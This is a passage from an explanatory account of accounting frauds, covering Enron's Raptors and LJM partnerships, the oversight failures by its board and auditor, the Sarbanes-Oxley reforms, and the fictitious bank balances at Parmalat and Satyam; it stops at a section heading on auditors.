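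At market prices, the entity has $70 million more than it owes. The company supplied that cushion by accepting a promise of $130 million for $200 million of shares. Now the investment loses 40% of its value, or $60 million, so the entity owes the company $190 million in total. Whether it can pay depends on the company's share price:

| Company's share price | Entity's shares ($ millions) | Entity owes ($ millions) | Shortfall ($ millions) |
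|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 200 | 190 | 0 |
| $45 | 180 | 190 | 10 |
| $40 | 160 | 190 | 30 |
| $30 | 120 | 190 | 70 |

At $50, the company reports a $60 million gain on the insurance, which cancels its loss on the investment. Its shareholders are still worse off, because the entity is paying with the company's own shares. At $40, the company must record a $30 million loss on debts that the entity cannot pay. At $30, the shortfall is larger than the loss the company set out to insure.

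The two prices are also likely to fall together. Investors who sell technology shares in a bad market will probably mark down a company that owns many of them, and a company whose investments are failing is worth less.

In October 2000, Enron tried to protect Talon from this danger by promising to compensate it if Enron's shares fell below $81, which meant that Enron was insuring its own insurer. The promise also undercut the 35% discount, which rested on the assumption that nobody could hedge the shares.

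### Keeping the Raptors solvent

Raptors II and IV resembled the first, and LJM2 took about $41 million out of each. Raptor III was even weaker because Enron used it to insure its stake in The New Power Company, a retail electricity business, and funded it with New Power shares. If those shares fell, Raptor III would owe Enron more while its assets lost value. Enron transferred the shares at $10.75 each, about a week before New Power went public at $21, and LJM2 received $39.5 million on the day of the offering. By mid-November 2000, the shares were below $10.

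By the end of 2000, the Raptors owed Enron slightly more than $500 million on their insurance contracts, and Raptors I and III could not pay. Enron first had the four Raptors guarantee one another's debts for 45 days, which carried it past the end of the financial year. In March 2001, Enron faced a $504 million loss on what the Raptors owed. It gave Raptors II and IV contracts for up to 30 million more Enron shares in exchange for promises to pay a further $828 million. It also linked the four Raptors' finances, and reported a loss of $36.6 million instead.

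The Raptors' contribution to Enron's pre-tax earnings varied greatly from quarter to quarter:

| $ millions | Reported | Without the Raptors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2000 | 364 | 295 | 69 |
| Fourth quarter 2000 | 286 | −176 | 462 |
| First quarter 2001 | 536 | 281 | 255 |
| Second quarter 2001 | 530 | 490 | 40 |
| Third quarter 2001, before the charge for ending the Raptors | −210 | −461 | 251 |
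| Total | 1,506 | 429 | 1,077 |

The total includes interest that the Raptors owed Enron. The Raptors concealed $954 million in investment losses, which is why Powers and colleagues wrote that Enron had overstated its earnings by almost $1 billion. They acknowledged that Enron might have limited some of these losses in other ways without the Raptors.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Some of the accounting was difficult even for specialists. If Fastow controlled the LJM partnerships, Enron arguably should have consolidated them. He managed both, but other investors had to approve some decisions and could vote to remove him from LJM2. Powers and colleagues studied the question in detail and found no clear answer in the accounting standards. A director would also have struggled to check the discount on restricted shares or to follow the March 2001 restructuring.

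An overseer could have found the main flaw in the Raptors without resolving any of this, by asking what they would use to pay Enron. Fastow's own department had answered that question in a May 2000 presentation to Enron's broadband business, describing the program as "not an economic hedge" and warning that a large fall in Enron's share price could return the credit risk to Enron.

Chewco's flaw would have emerged if someone had asked who was supplying the 3% equity and whether they could lose it. In November 1997, Fastow showed a committee of directors a diagram that included $11 million of equity but not its source. Andersen's chief executive later testified that the auditors had known that a bank provided $11.4 million but not that cash secured part of it. They had, however, traced the JEDI payment that supplied the cash. When Enron's staff went through the files in late October 2001,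 they found the letter that set up the cash reserve. Enron and Andersen agreed that it disqualified Chewco.

A direct question would have been less useful for the asset sales, because Fastow and the chief accounting officer would presumably have denied promising to protect LJM from losses if they were hiding such a promise. The overseers faced concealment here, but the repeated buybacks gave them a reason to ask people outside Fastow's department.

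### From the October charge to bankruptcy

Enron ended the Raptors in September 2001, when its shares were at $27. On 16 October it announced a resulting charge of $544 million after tax, or $710 million before tax. The same day its chairman, Kenneth Lay, told analysts that shareholders' equity would fall by $1.2 billion.

Most of this reduction, $1 billion, corrected an elementary error. Enron had given the Raptors shares and share contracts in return for promissory notes, and had counted the notes as new capital before they were paid. As Herdman explained, a company must generally deduct such notes from equity.

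The SEC asked for information, and Enron replaced Fastow on 24 October. On 8 November Enron withdrew its accounts for 1997 to 2000 and disclosed that Fastow had made more than $30 million from the LJM partnerships. It also dismissed Glisan, by then its treasurer, and one of its lawyers, as CNN (2001) reported. Both had invested $5,800 in the same partnership as Fastow's family foundation and received about $1 million each. Enron gave these corrections:

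| $ millions | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net income as first reported | 105 | 703 | 893 | 979 |
| Chewco and JEDI | −45 | −107 | −153 | −91 |
| Swap Sub (Rhythms) | 0 | 0 | −95 | −8 |
| Corrections that auditors had earlier proposed | −51 | −6 | −2 | −33 |
| Restated net income | 9 | 590 | 643 | 847 |
| Debt added | 711 | 561 | 685 | 628 |

The restatement reduced profit by $591 million over the four years. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Enron faces Nov. 26 deadline on partnership collateral* put the additional debt at $2.59 billion, but that figure is the sum of four year-end balances, which probably include much of the same debt. None of the four balances exceeded $711 million.

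The restatement also left the Raptors' reported profits in place. Even after the October charge, Enron had recognized $367 million of pre-tax earnings from them. Batson (2003) investigated nearly all of Enron's significant SPEs and concluded in *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* that Enron had used them with six accounting techniques to manipulate its accounts. The wider scope of his investigation helps explain why his adjusted profit for 2000 was only $42 million, compared with $847 million in Enron's restatement.

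Enron still reported more than $60 billion of assets, and its restated accounts showed a profit every year. But its trading business and the terms of some of its debts depended on its credit rating. Dynegy, a smaller rival, agreed in early November to buy Enron. On 12 November a rating downgrade triggered a clause that could force Enron to repay $690 million. A week later Enron warned that another downgrade could make $3.9 billion of partnership-related debt due, which it could not survive, according to Fox News' *Enron Hits Decade Low After Debt Warning*. Standard & Poor's, a rating agency, still thought Enron had enough cash to last until the merger, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Enron’s Shares Fall on Debt Concerns*.

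Dynegy withdrew from the merger on 28 November, saying Enron had breached the agreement. By then Enron's bonds had lost their investment-grade rating, and the $3.9 billion was due. Enron's shares, which had peaked at $85 eleven months earlier, fell to 61 cents, as PBS reported in *Energy Giant Enron on Verge of Bankruptcy* (2001). Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

Enron's advisers in the bankruptcy later told Batson that the company was already insolvent on 31 December 1999, before it created the first Raptor. They had a reason to prefer an early date, since it could help them recover more of the money Enron had paid out.

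## Why Enron's board, auditor and regulators did not intervene

Enron's directors were well qualified to supervise it. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee for more than ten years, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school. Another member, John Wakeham, was a chartered accountant. Enron valued each director's pay in 2000 at about $350,000, more than twice the average for American listed companies. The board had five regular meetings a year. Each time, the committees met for an hour or two, and then the full board met for another hour or two. Directors could recall only two occasions in many years when anyone had voted against a proposal.

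After the collapse, Powers and colleagues concluded that managers had withheld important information from the board and that directors had failed to examine what they did receive. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which interviewed 13 directors, went further and found that the board "knowingly allowed" high-risk accounting. All 13 denied failing in their duties and said they had reasonably relied on managers, Arthur Andersen and Enron's law firm, Vinson & Elkins. Herbert Winokur, who chaired the finance committee, called a directorship a "part-time job" and said directors could not fix problems that others had concealed from them. In *Taking stock of Enron's board* (Babineck, 2002), the directors' lawyer made the same argument and added that the law permits such reliance.

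### What Andersen told the audit committee

On 7 February 1999, the audit committee met in London for about 90 minutes. David Duncan, who led Andersen's work for Enron, gave members a one-page document rating aspects of Enron's accounting as high, medium or low risk. All four issues on the page, including "highly structured transactions", had at least one "high". In notes he did not hand out, Duncan wrote that Andersen was "on board" but that many of the practices "push limits". A lawyer for another Andersen partner at the meeting told the Senate subcommittee that the auditors had said this aloud. No director objected or asked for a second opinion. Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001.

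Some of this evidence comes from lawyers for Andersen's side, who had good reason in 2002 to show that the auditors had warned the board. Jaedicke testified that he knew the transactions were risky and innovative but did not recall hearing that they pushed limits. He said that when the committee asked Andersen's partners about the deals, they usually said they were comfortable with them. Both accounts may be true, since Andersen rated the accounting high risk and approved it anyway. But the directors received the page of ratings, which gave them an obvious reason to ask how Enron's profits would look under more cautious accounting.

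### The ethics waiver

Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting from a company that did business with Enron, unless the chief executive found that this would not harm Enron. Kenneth Lay waived the rule so that Andrew Fastow could run the LJM partnerships, and asked the board to ratify the waiver. Directors approved the first partnership on 28 June 1999 in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. They had received the papers by fax three days earlier. Some later said that an outside firm's opinion on the fairness of the Rhythms deal had reassured them, but the firm delivered it in August, after the deal had closed.

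Enron's directors understood that Fastow, its chief financial officer, would be negotiating with Enron on behalf of a business he partly owned, so complexity did not hide the conflict of interest from them. When they approved LJM2 that October, they discussed the danger and decided that controls could contain it. They also expected Fastow to buy assets faster and more cheaply than a stranger could, which Powers and colleagues accepted as a legitimate potential advantage. Robert Campbell, a former chairman of the oil company Sunoco, told the Senate subcommittee's staff that he would have voted against such a proposal and resigned if the board had adopted it.

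Andersen's technical experts had seen the same problem. In May 1999 one of them, Benjamin Neuhausen, wrote to Duncan that the idea involved "conflicts galore" and asked why any director in his right mind would approve it. Duncan replied that he agreed and had made Andersen's acceptance conditional on the board's approval. Five months later, the finance committee's minutes listed Andersen's review among the safeguards for LJM2. The board approved the scheme partly because it was relying on Andersen, which was itself relying on the board to judge it.

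### The controls on LJM

The board required Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, and its chief risk officer, Richard Buy, to approve every deal with LJM2. Causey saw his job mainly as checking that the right people had signed, and Buy concentrated on Enron's risk. In October 2000 Fastow told the finance committee that Jeffrey Skilling also approved every deal, but Skilling later said he had not known of any such duty. Some approval forms came with the boxes already checked. In at least 13 deals with LJM2, the people negotiating for Enron reported to Fastow. Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, said he complained to Skilling about this in March 2000, but Skilling remembered only a conversation about McMahon's pay.

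The directors did not know how weak the managers' checks were, but their own checks were not much better. In February 2000, the audit committee spent at most half an hour on a single page that listed eight of the ten LJM deals, each described in ten words or fewer. A year later, the list ran to two pages and omitted the deals in which Enron had bought assets back. Committee members never asked for the approval forms, most of which were only a few pages long.

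Enron's directors also failed to find out how much Fastow was earning. In May 2000 he told the finance committee that he spent three hours a week on LJM and that LJM2 expected a return of about 18% a year. That October he showed his own investors a figure of 51%. The same month, the finance committee asked for a review of his earnings from LJM. Charles LeMaistre, chairman of the compensation committee, twice asked Enron's head of compensation for the outside income of all senior officers. He did not name Fastow because he feared starting gossip. When no figures came, he dropped the matter.

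A year later, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Fastow's profits, LeMaistre and another director telephoned him. Fastow said he had received $45 million, and LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes. Enron put Fastow on leave the next day. The directors could have demanded his tax documents from the partnerships earlier, as Powers and colleagues pointed out. If they had only asked him what he earned, he might have lied, as he did on that call when they asked whether other employees had profited.

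### Warnings and missing facts

The subcommittee's staff listed more than a dozen warnings that should have worried the board. Some, such as Skilling's resignation in August 2001 and the falling share price, look ominous mainly because Enron later failed. The presentation on the first Raptor, in May 2000, was a much stronger warning. Its five pages listed "accounting scrutiny" as the first risk and a large fall in Enron's share price as the second. The corporate secretary noted at the meeting that the structure "does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility", meaning swings in reported profit.

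Powers and colleagues thought many directors had not understood the Raptors. But at least one, Norman Blake, told the subcommittee's staff he had known that the Raptors involved "very creative" accounting. In April 2001, the finance committee saw a chart that Winokur had requested. It showed that Enron might have to provide about 35 million shares if Enron's share price fell from about $60 to $40 and the Raptors' other assets became worthless.

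| Subject | What directors were told | What they were not told |
|---|---|---|
| LJM | Fastow ran it, and in six months it had added over $200 million to Enron's earnings | Its actual returns, other employees' stakes and Enron's buybacks |
| Raptors | They relied on Enron's own shares | By March 2001 they were about $500 million short, and Enron restructured them to avoid reporting a loss |
| Accounting | Andersen rated several practices high risk | Andersen's partners had debated whether to keep Enron as a client |

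The two investigations disagreed about Raptor III, which managers never presented to the board. A February 2001 list of LJM deals included "Raptors I, II, III, IV", and the Senate subcommittee thought a single question about the list would have exposed Raptor III. Powers and colleagues argued, in effect, that directors had reason to think the later Raptors were copies of the first. They did not blame the board for Raptor III or for the March 2001 restructuring. The directors' defense is convincing for those two deals, but not for the decision to let Fastow run LJM or for the year in which nobody found out what he earned.

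Financial ties may have made some directors reluctant to challenge managers. By Babineck's count, ten of the 15 most recent independent directors, excluding Powers and Troubh, had ties that could compromise their independence. In 2000 Enron paid Wakeham $72,000 for consulting and another director, John Urquhart, almost $494,000. Directors with large stakes in the company were not necessarily vigilant either. Robert Belfer, who reportedly lost about $1 billion when Enron's shares collapsed, had thrown away LJM2's offering document unread when it came in the mail. The document named two more of Enron's finance staff as principals and advertised their access to inside information.

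### Andersen's fees and its private doubts

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron, and over several years it charged $5.7 million for advice on LJM and Chewco. When its auditors examined those deals, they were judging their own firm's advice. Jaedicke considered this an advantage because Andersen could help get the accounting right from the start. Early involvement can prevent mistakes, but only if the auditor is willing to reject a deal.

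Andersen's partners were privately much more worried about Enron than they appeared to the audit committee. They put Enron in their "maximum" risk category in 1999 and 2000. On 5 February 2001, 14 partners met to decide whether to keep it as a client. According to an email sent the next day, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, LJM's effect on Enron's profits, and mark-to-market earnings that amounted to "intelligent gambling". They kept Enron, concluding that they had the right people and procedures to manage the risk.

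Andersen's partners reportedly also decided to suggest a special board committee to check whether the LJM deals were fair. Duncan and a colleague met the audit committee a week later, and Enron's managers were absent for part of the meeting. Powers and colleagues found no evidence that the two auditors raised the proposal or any of their concerns. Duncan reported that Andersen had found no material weaknesses. In March, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron audit.

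That autumn, as the SEC began to investigate Enron, Andersen employees shredded documents about the company. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm soon stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions.

### The SEC, analysts and rating agencies

The SEC could demand answers from Enron, but the staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs found that the SEC had not reviewed the company's annual reports for 1998, 1999 or 2000. Conflicts of interest may help explain why ten of the 15 analysts who followed Enron still recommended its shares on 8 November 2001, the day it withdrew four years of accounts. Rating agencies could ask for confidential information, but the committee's staff thought they had accepted Enron's explanations too easily. The agencies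 rated Enron's debt as investment grade until four days before its bankruptcy.

### The people who saw trouble

Jonathan Weil, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, published an article about energy traders' profits in the paper's Texas edition on 20 September 2000. Weil had read the companies' public filings and asked accounting experts about them. Malcolm Gladwell later recounted that $747 million of what Enron said it had earned in the second quarter of 2000 was unrealized, and that without it Enron would have reported a loss.

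A friend pointed Jim Chanos, who ran an investment firm that specialized in short selling, to the article. Chanos described the episode in testimony quoted in *Chanos on Hedge Funds and Short Selling* (2011). He studied Enron's filings and began betting against its shares that November. Enron was earning only about 7% on its capital before tax, even though it booked profits early, and Chanos thought the capital probably cost more than that. He also read the footnotes about LJM repeatedly but could not work out what the deals did. In *'Anyone Could Have Seen Enron Coming'* (Chanos, 2013), he recalled presenting Enron as an investment idea at his firm's conference in February 2001. Senior executives were selling shares, and several left the company that spring.

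At Chanos's suggestion, Bethany McLean looked at Enron, and on 5 March 2001 she asked in *Fortune* whether it was overpriced. She found that even analysts who recommended its shares struggled to explain how it made money. Weil, Chanos and McLean had all found good reasons not to buy the shares, but they had not discovered Chewco's missing equity or the losses in the Raptors, and they could not have proved fraud with the evidence they had.

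Sherron Watkins knew much more because she worked inside Enron. She was an accountant who had spent eight years at Andersen, and in June 2001 she returned to Fastow's department to list assets that Enron might sell. On 15 August, the day after Enron announced Skilling's resignation, she sent Lay an anonymous one-page letter that criticized the Raptors in particular and warned that Enron might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". A week later she identified herself and met Lay for about an hour.

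Lay took Watkins's letter seriously but, over her objection, gave the investigation to Vinson & Elkins, which had worked on some of the deals. Enron and the firm agreed that the lawyers would not question Andersen's accounting or examine every transaction in detail. Besides Watkins, the lawyers formally interviewed eight Enron officers and two Andersen partners, most of whom had reason to defend the deals. They did not interview anyone who had left Enron.

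In its letter of 15 October, which Baird and Picker (2002) reproduced in *Class 4*, the law firm advised against a wider investigation. It described the accounting as "creative and aggressive" and worried about "bad cosmetics". Watkins had reported a rumor that Skilling had promised Fastow that LJM would never lose money. Fastow denied there was such a promise, and Causey said he knew of none. The lawyers also learned that LJM had already got its money back from each Raptor, but they accepted Andersen's assurance that this complied with the rules.

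The outside directors did not see Watkins's letter until Enron had begun to collapse. In early October, managers and lawyers told them only that an anonymous employee had raised concerns about LJM. In September, Lay had called Enron's shares "an incredible bargain" in an online chat with employees, as Senator John McCain recalled at a 2002 hearing published in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Collapse of Enron* (2005).

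### Why capable people deferred

Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that most auditors who approve bad accounts do so out of bias rather than corruption. They come to believe what suits their clients, especially when the rules leave room for judgment. In one experiment, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to accept its accounting than those who imagined working for another company that did business with it. Such bias could explain why Andersen mistakenly approved the Rhythms structure, but it does not easily explain why partners who privately thought LJM was a bad idea did not tell the audit committee.

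Directors may also have stayed silent because they misread one another. James Westphal and Michael Bednar surveyed outside directors of medium-sized American companies for *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards* (2005). They found that directors tended to underestimate how many colleagues shared their doubts about the company's strategy. At companies performing badly, this made them less likely to speak up. Such a misunderstanding seems plausible at Enron, because its directors rarely talked between meetings and did not normally meet without managers. But this explanation applies only if directors had private doubts, and most of Enron's directors told the Senate subcommittee that they had few or none. Wakeham was an exception, having worried that Andersen might be too close to Enron's managers.

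Steven Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke University, put more weight on complexity. In *Rethinking the Disclosure Paradigm in a World of Complexity* (2004), he argued that some deals are so complicated that too few investors can understand them even when a company discloses everything. He examined 20 summaries of deals involving special-purpose entities and found they averaged 40 pages. Gladwell multiplied this by Enron's roughly 3,000 entities and got 120,000 pages. Schwarcz proposed that companies bar managers from having conflicts of interest in deals too complex for disclosure to protect investors. That rule would have kept Fastow out of LJM, and applying it would not have required anyone to understand the Raptors.

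Gladwell thought that much of the truth about Enron was public and that too few people had read it. This is right about the unrealized profits, which Weil found in the filings, but less convincing about the Raptors, because Enron chose to describe those complicated deals badly. Its annual report for 2000 covered its dealings with LJM and other related entities in a footnote of about a page, which the Senate subcommittee called "nearly unintelligible". In November 2001, under pressure from the press and regulators, Enron published a much clearer explanation in nine pages.

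Schwarcz's argument is a weaker excuse for directors than for investors, because directors could question the people who designed the deals. At the Commerce Committee's hearing, Senator Peter Fitzgerald called Enron's deals "ridiculously complex transactions that boil down to simple games". That is a fair description of the Raptors, although this was easier to see in 2002 than in 2000.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

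Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after the telecommunications company WorldCom revealed its own fraud. Many of the act's provisions address failures that had occurred at Enron.

| Provision | Failure at Enron |
|---|---|
| The PCAOB registers, inspects and disciplines auditors of listed companies | The accounting profession had largely policed itself |
| Auditors may not sell clients internal auditing and many kinds of consulting | Andersen audited deals on which it had advised |
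| Independent audit committees appoint, pay and oversee the auditor, and set up a channel for anonymous complaints | Directors rarely spoke to Andersen outside meetings and did not see Watkins's letter |
| Chief executives and finance chiefs certify the accounts | Skilling said he had no detailed understanding of the Raptors |
| Managers assess the company's financial controls, and at larger companies the auditor reports on them too | The controls on LJM existed mainly on paper |
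| Companies disclose ethics waivers for senior financial officers | Investors did not learn clearly what the board had allowed Fastow to do |
| Companies may not make most personal loans to directors and executives | Lay drew $77 million from a company credit line in a year and repaid it in shares |
| The SEC reviews every listed company's filings at least once every three years | Three of Enron's annual reports went unreviewed |

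The act also requires companies to disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert and, if not, why not. This requirement would have changed little at Enron, where the audit committee's chairman was already an accounting professor.

The effects of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act are hard to measure because most of it applied to nearly all listed companies at once. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 100 studies in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014). They concluded that the quality of financial reporting had probably improved, but that researchers could not say with confidence how much of the improvement the act had caused or whether its benefits exceeded its costs.

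The best evidence comes from a rule that at first exempted companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million from reporting on their controls. Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) compares companies just above and below that threshold. Those that had to comply reported more conservative earnings but paid much higher audit fees, and the requirement reduced the market value of small companies overall.

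Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. He found that those open to inspection reported more weaknesses in clients' controls and more often warned that a client might fail. This suggests that even the prospect of an inspection makes auditors more willing to report problems.

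The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for employees who report fraud worked less well at first. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Richard Moberly's study of the first three years of cases, found that only 3.6% of employees who complained of retaliation won at the initial stage, and 6.5% of those who appealed to an administrative judge won.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies still pay their own auditors, although the audit committee now controls the appointment. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore wanted auditors to serve fixed terms during which the client could not dismiss them. The act instead requires the partner in charge of an audit to be replaced after five years, and the replacement can come from the same firm.

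## Invented bank balances at Parmalat and Satyam, 2003–2009

Parmalat, the Italian dairy group, and Satyam, the Indian software company, each reported more than a billion dollars in bank balances that did not exist. Firms from large international networks audited both companies. To check the balances, the auditors needed a truthful reply from the banks to a short letter, whereas Enron's auditors had faced difficult questions about accounting rules.

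### How a bank confirmation works

The letter, called a confirmation request, usually covers more than the balance. Gadzhieva (2026), in *Confirmation Letter Current PCAOB and GAAS Requirements*, lists loans, unused credit, collateral and guarantees among the things American auditors ask about. Banks keep customers' affairs confidential, so the client normally has to authorize the reply. The client's staff therefore have a legitimate reason to handle the request before it goes out.

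| Step | How a dishonest client can interfere | How the auditor can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The auditor chooses which accounts to confirm | Leave an account off the list | Compare the list with earlier years and with payment records |
| 2. The auditor addresses the request, and the client authorizes a reply | Supply a false address or contact | Look up the bank's details independently |
| 3. The auditor sends the request by post, courier or electronic service | Offer to send it, then keep it | Send it from outside the client's offices and systems |
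| 4. A bank officer looks up the accounts and answers | Bribe the officer | Write to a central department of the bank |
| 5. The bank replies to the auditor | Intercept the reply and substitute a forgery | Receive it directly, and call the bank if anything looks odd |
| 6. The auditor compares the reply with the books | Explain a difference away or produce a second letter | Ask the bank again |

A client who handles both the auditor's request to the bank and the reply can fake the reply without involving the bank. If the auditor handles both, the client needs an accomplice at the bank or other outside party that supposedly holds the money, a danger that later arose with Wirecard's escrow accounts. Even an accurate reply gives the balance on only one date. A company can borrow money the day before and repay it the day after, which is one reason for the auditor to ask about loans in the same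 letter.

### Parmalat's account in New York

Calisto Tanzi founded Parmalat and ran it as chairman and chief executive. According to the SEC's *First Amended Complaint* (2004), from 1995 or earlier the company hid losses in "nominee" entities that it owned and that did no real business. If a customer would never pay, a Parmalat company could transfer the unpaid bill to a nominee at full value instead of recording a loss. If a subsidiary lost money on exchange rates, a nominee invented a currency contract with a matching gain. Parmalat also sent about €350 million to the Tanzi family's businesses between 1997 and 2003 and disguised the payments as debts owed by unrelated customers.

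An unpaid bill looks more suspicious the older it gets. A company can remove it by recording that the customer has paid, but the books must then show where the money is held, and a bank can check whether it is there.

Parmalat set up a nominee called Bonlat in the Cayman Islands in 1998 and immediately moved about €1.5 billion of nonexistent assets into it from two older nominees. Bonlat's worthless assets reached about $2 billion at the end of 2001 and $7 billion a year later. By then its books showed €3.95 billion of cash and securities at Bank of America in New York.

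The evidence for this account was a letter dated 6 March 2003, apparently from the bank. Parmalat had forged the letter and the account statements. Its staff reportedly scanned the bank's logo from a genuine document and ran the page through a fax machine, which made the poor image look natural. Grant Thornton, Bonlat's auditor, relied on the letter when it certified Bonlat's 2002 accounts. The bank had no account in Bonlat's name, so either it never received a genuine request for confirmation or its answer never reached the auditor.

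Italian law required listed companies to change their main auditor after nine years, and Deloitte & Touche had taken over the group accounts from Grant Thornton in 1999. The law was meant to bring in new scrutiny, but Grant Thornton continued to audit some subsidiaries, including Bonlat, where the most was hidden. Deloitte signed group accounts that depended on Grant Thornton's work. It could have asked to see how Grant Thornton had obtained the letter.

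### Heavy borrowing beside idle cash

Investors could not see that Bonlat's account was fictitious, but they could see that Parmalat kept borrowing while it reported plenty of cash. Its main operating company, Parmalat S.p.A., gave lenders these figures, with lira amounts converted here at the fixed euro rate:

| Year end | Long-term debt (€ billions) | Cash and equivalents (€ billions) |
|---|---|---|
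| 1996 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 1997 | 1.31 | 0.99 |
| 1998 | 2.52 | 1.11 |
| 1999 | 2.89 | 1.28 |
| 2000 | 3.30 | 1.86 |
| 2001 | 3.25 | 1.40 |

Idle cash is expensive for a borrower. At the end of 2002, the Parmalat group reported €5.4 billion of debt and €3.36 billion of cash and marketable securities. (The SEC's complaints do not reconcile the second figure with the €3.95 billion supposedly in Bonlat's account alone.) If the group paid three percentage points more on its debt than it earned on its cash, holding the cash cost about €100 million a year, more than a quarter of its reported pre-tax profit.

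An honest company may do this because it would owe tax on foreign cash it brought home, or because it is saving for an acquisition. When American investors asked Parmalat about its cash in March 2001, it replied that finance subsidiaries held much of the money in places with lower taxes, such as Luxembourg and Ireland, "but in any event within Europe". In April it told them the finance chief had confirmed that most of the cash was in high-quality investments.

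These investors had noticed the right problem, but they were asking the people with the most reason to lie. They had no right to question Parmalat's bank, but they could have tested the story by refusing to lend more until Parmalat used some of its cash to repay debt. In 2003 Parmalat told prospective lenders it had done almost exactly this, spending €2.9 billion of spare cash to buy back its own debt. There had been no buybacks, and Bonlat had produced false documents for them.

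Parmalat replaced its finance chief, Fausto Tonna, in March 2003 to calm investors, but kept publishing false figures. On 11 November its auditor refused to approve the half-year accounts, partly because Parmalat could not verify €500 million supposedly in a Cayman Islands hedge fund. Parmalat promised to withdraw the money but announced in early December that it could not. It also failed to repay a €150 million bond on time, although that was less than 5% of the cash and securities it claimed to have.

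On 9 December, Tanzi and his son Stefano met a New York investment firm to discuss a possible buyout. When someone at the firm mentioned the large cash balance, Stefano Tanzi replied that the cash was not there and Parmalat had only €500 million. The next day, the firm's restructuring specialists told the Tanzis that they would have to disclose this, and broke off the talks when the Tanzis were unwilling, according to the SEC. On 17 December, Bank of America told Grant Thornton that Bonlat had no account there, as reported in *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?* (2003). Parmalat admitted the shortfall two days later and filed for bankruptcy on 24 December.

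Parmalat had reported debts of €6.4 billion but owed at least €14.3 billion. Its net worth was about €13.3 billion lower than it had claimed, so the fictitious account equaled less than a third of the difference. Enrico Bondi, the administrator who took over the company, sued Deloitte and Grant Thornton, accusing them of helping executives conceal the fraud, VOA reported.

### False invoices and two sets of bank statements at Satyam

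Satyam sold information-technology services from Hyderabad and employed more than 50,000 people. Its shares traded in India and, through depositary receipts, in New York. According to a 2011 SEC complaint, managers had staff enter 6,603 false invoices between 2003 and September 2008, some for customers that did not exist. Satyam's business unit heads would have recognized that their teams had never done the work, so managers gave certain employees a "super user" login that let them add the invoices to revenue while hiding them from the unit heads.

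The false invoices contributed $1.12 billion of the $7.35 billion in revenue that Satyam reported over those years. Their share grew from 8% in the financial year ending in March 2004 to 21% in the six months to September 2008. Satyam also had to show that customers had paid, so managers forged statements for its account at the Bank of Baroda and invented fixed deposits at several other banks.

| $ millions | Bank of Baroda, actual | Bank of Baroda, claimed | Fixed deposits and interest, actual | Fixed deposits and interest, claimed |
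|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 3.7 | 64.3 | 4.4 | 252.0 |
| March 2005 | 10.3 | 83.0 | 0.3 | 417.1 |
| March 2006 | 6.3 | 218.2 | 26.5 | 432.7 |
| March 2007 | 11.5 | 79.4 | 13.4 | 780.8 |
| March 2008 | 11.0 | 214.5 | 2.2 | 912.7 |
| September 2008 | 10.8 | 379.6 | 2.1 | 784.6 |

In March 2004 the two gaps already totaled $308 million, although the SEC counted only $46 million of false revenue in the preceding year. The falsification therefore probably began before the period the SEC examined.

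Satyam's accounts department had the true figures for at least one account, because the bank emailed a statement every day and the department filed it. According to Business Standard's summary of findings by the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, the office of the chairman, Ramalinga Raju, sent a second statement with a higher balance by internal courier each month, and the staff used that one to reconcile the books. Raju's office also kept the receipts for the fixed deposits, and only designated executives could show them to the auditors.

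### The Maytas purchase and Raju's letter

On 16 December 2008, Satyam announced that it would buy control of Maytas Properties and Maytas Infra, two real-estate and construction companies that Raju and his brother controlled, for about $1.6 billion. Raju later explained that the purchase was meant to replace Satyam's fictitious cash with real land and buildings, and that the family's companies could wait for payment.

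Investors had not detected the fraud, but they could see that Satyam was about to hand most of its liquid assets to its chairman's family for businesses unrelated to software. They objected to this conflict of interest on a conference call that morning, and the depositary receipts fell from $12.55 to $5.70 in a day. The shareholders' opposition led Satyam to abandon the purchase that evening, which removed the last way to cover up the fraud.

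Raju confessed on 7 January 2009 in a letter to the board, which SEBI's *Order in the matter of Satyam Computer Services Ltd* (2014) quotes at length. He wrote that 50.4 billion of the 53.6 billion rupees Satyam reported in cash and bank balances did not exist, and neither did 3.8 billion rupees of accrued interest. Satyam had also overstated what customers owed by 4.9 billion rupees and left out a liability of 12.3 billion. It had reported an operating profit of 6.5 billion rupees for the latest quarter, when the true figure was 0.6 billion.

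According to Raju, a small gap between real and reported profits had grown with the company until it became unmanageable. He and the other founding shareholders owned little of Satyam by then, so poor results might have led to a takeover and exposed the gap. He said it was like "riding a tiger, not knowing how to get off without being eaten". Investigators confirmed his main claim about the cash, but his account of the motives should be treated with more caution, because SEBI later found that he and others had profited from the fraud.

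### What the auditors did with the banks' replies

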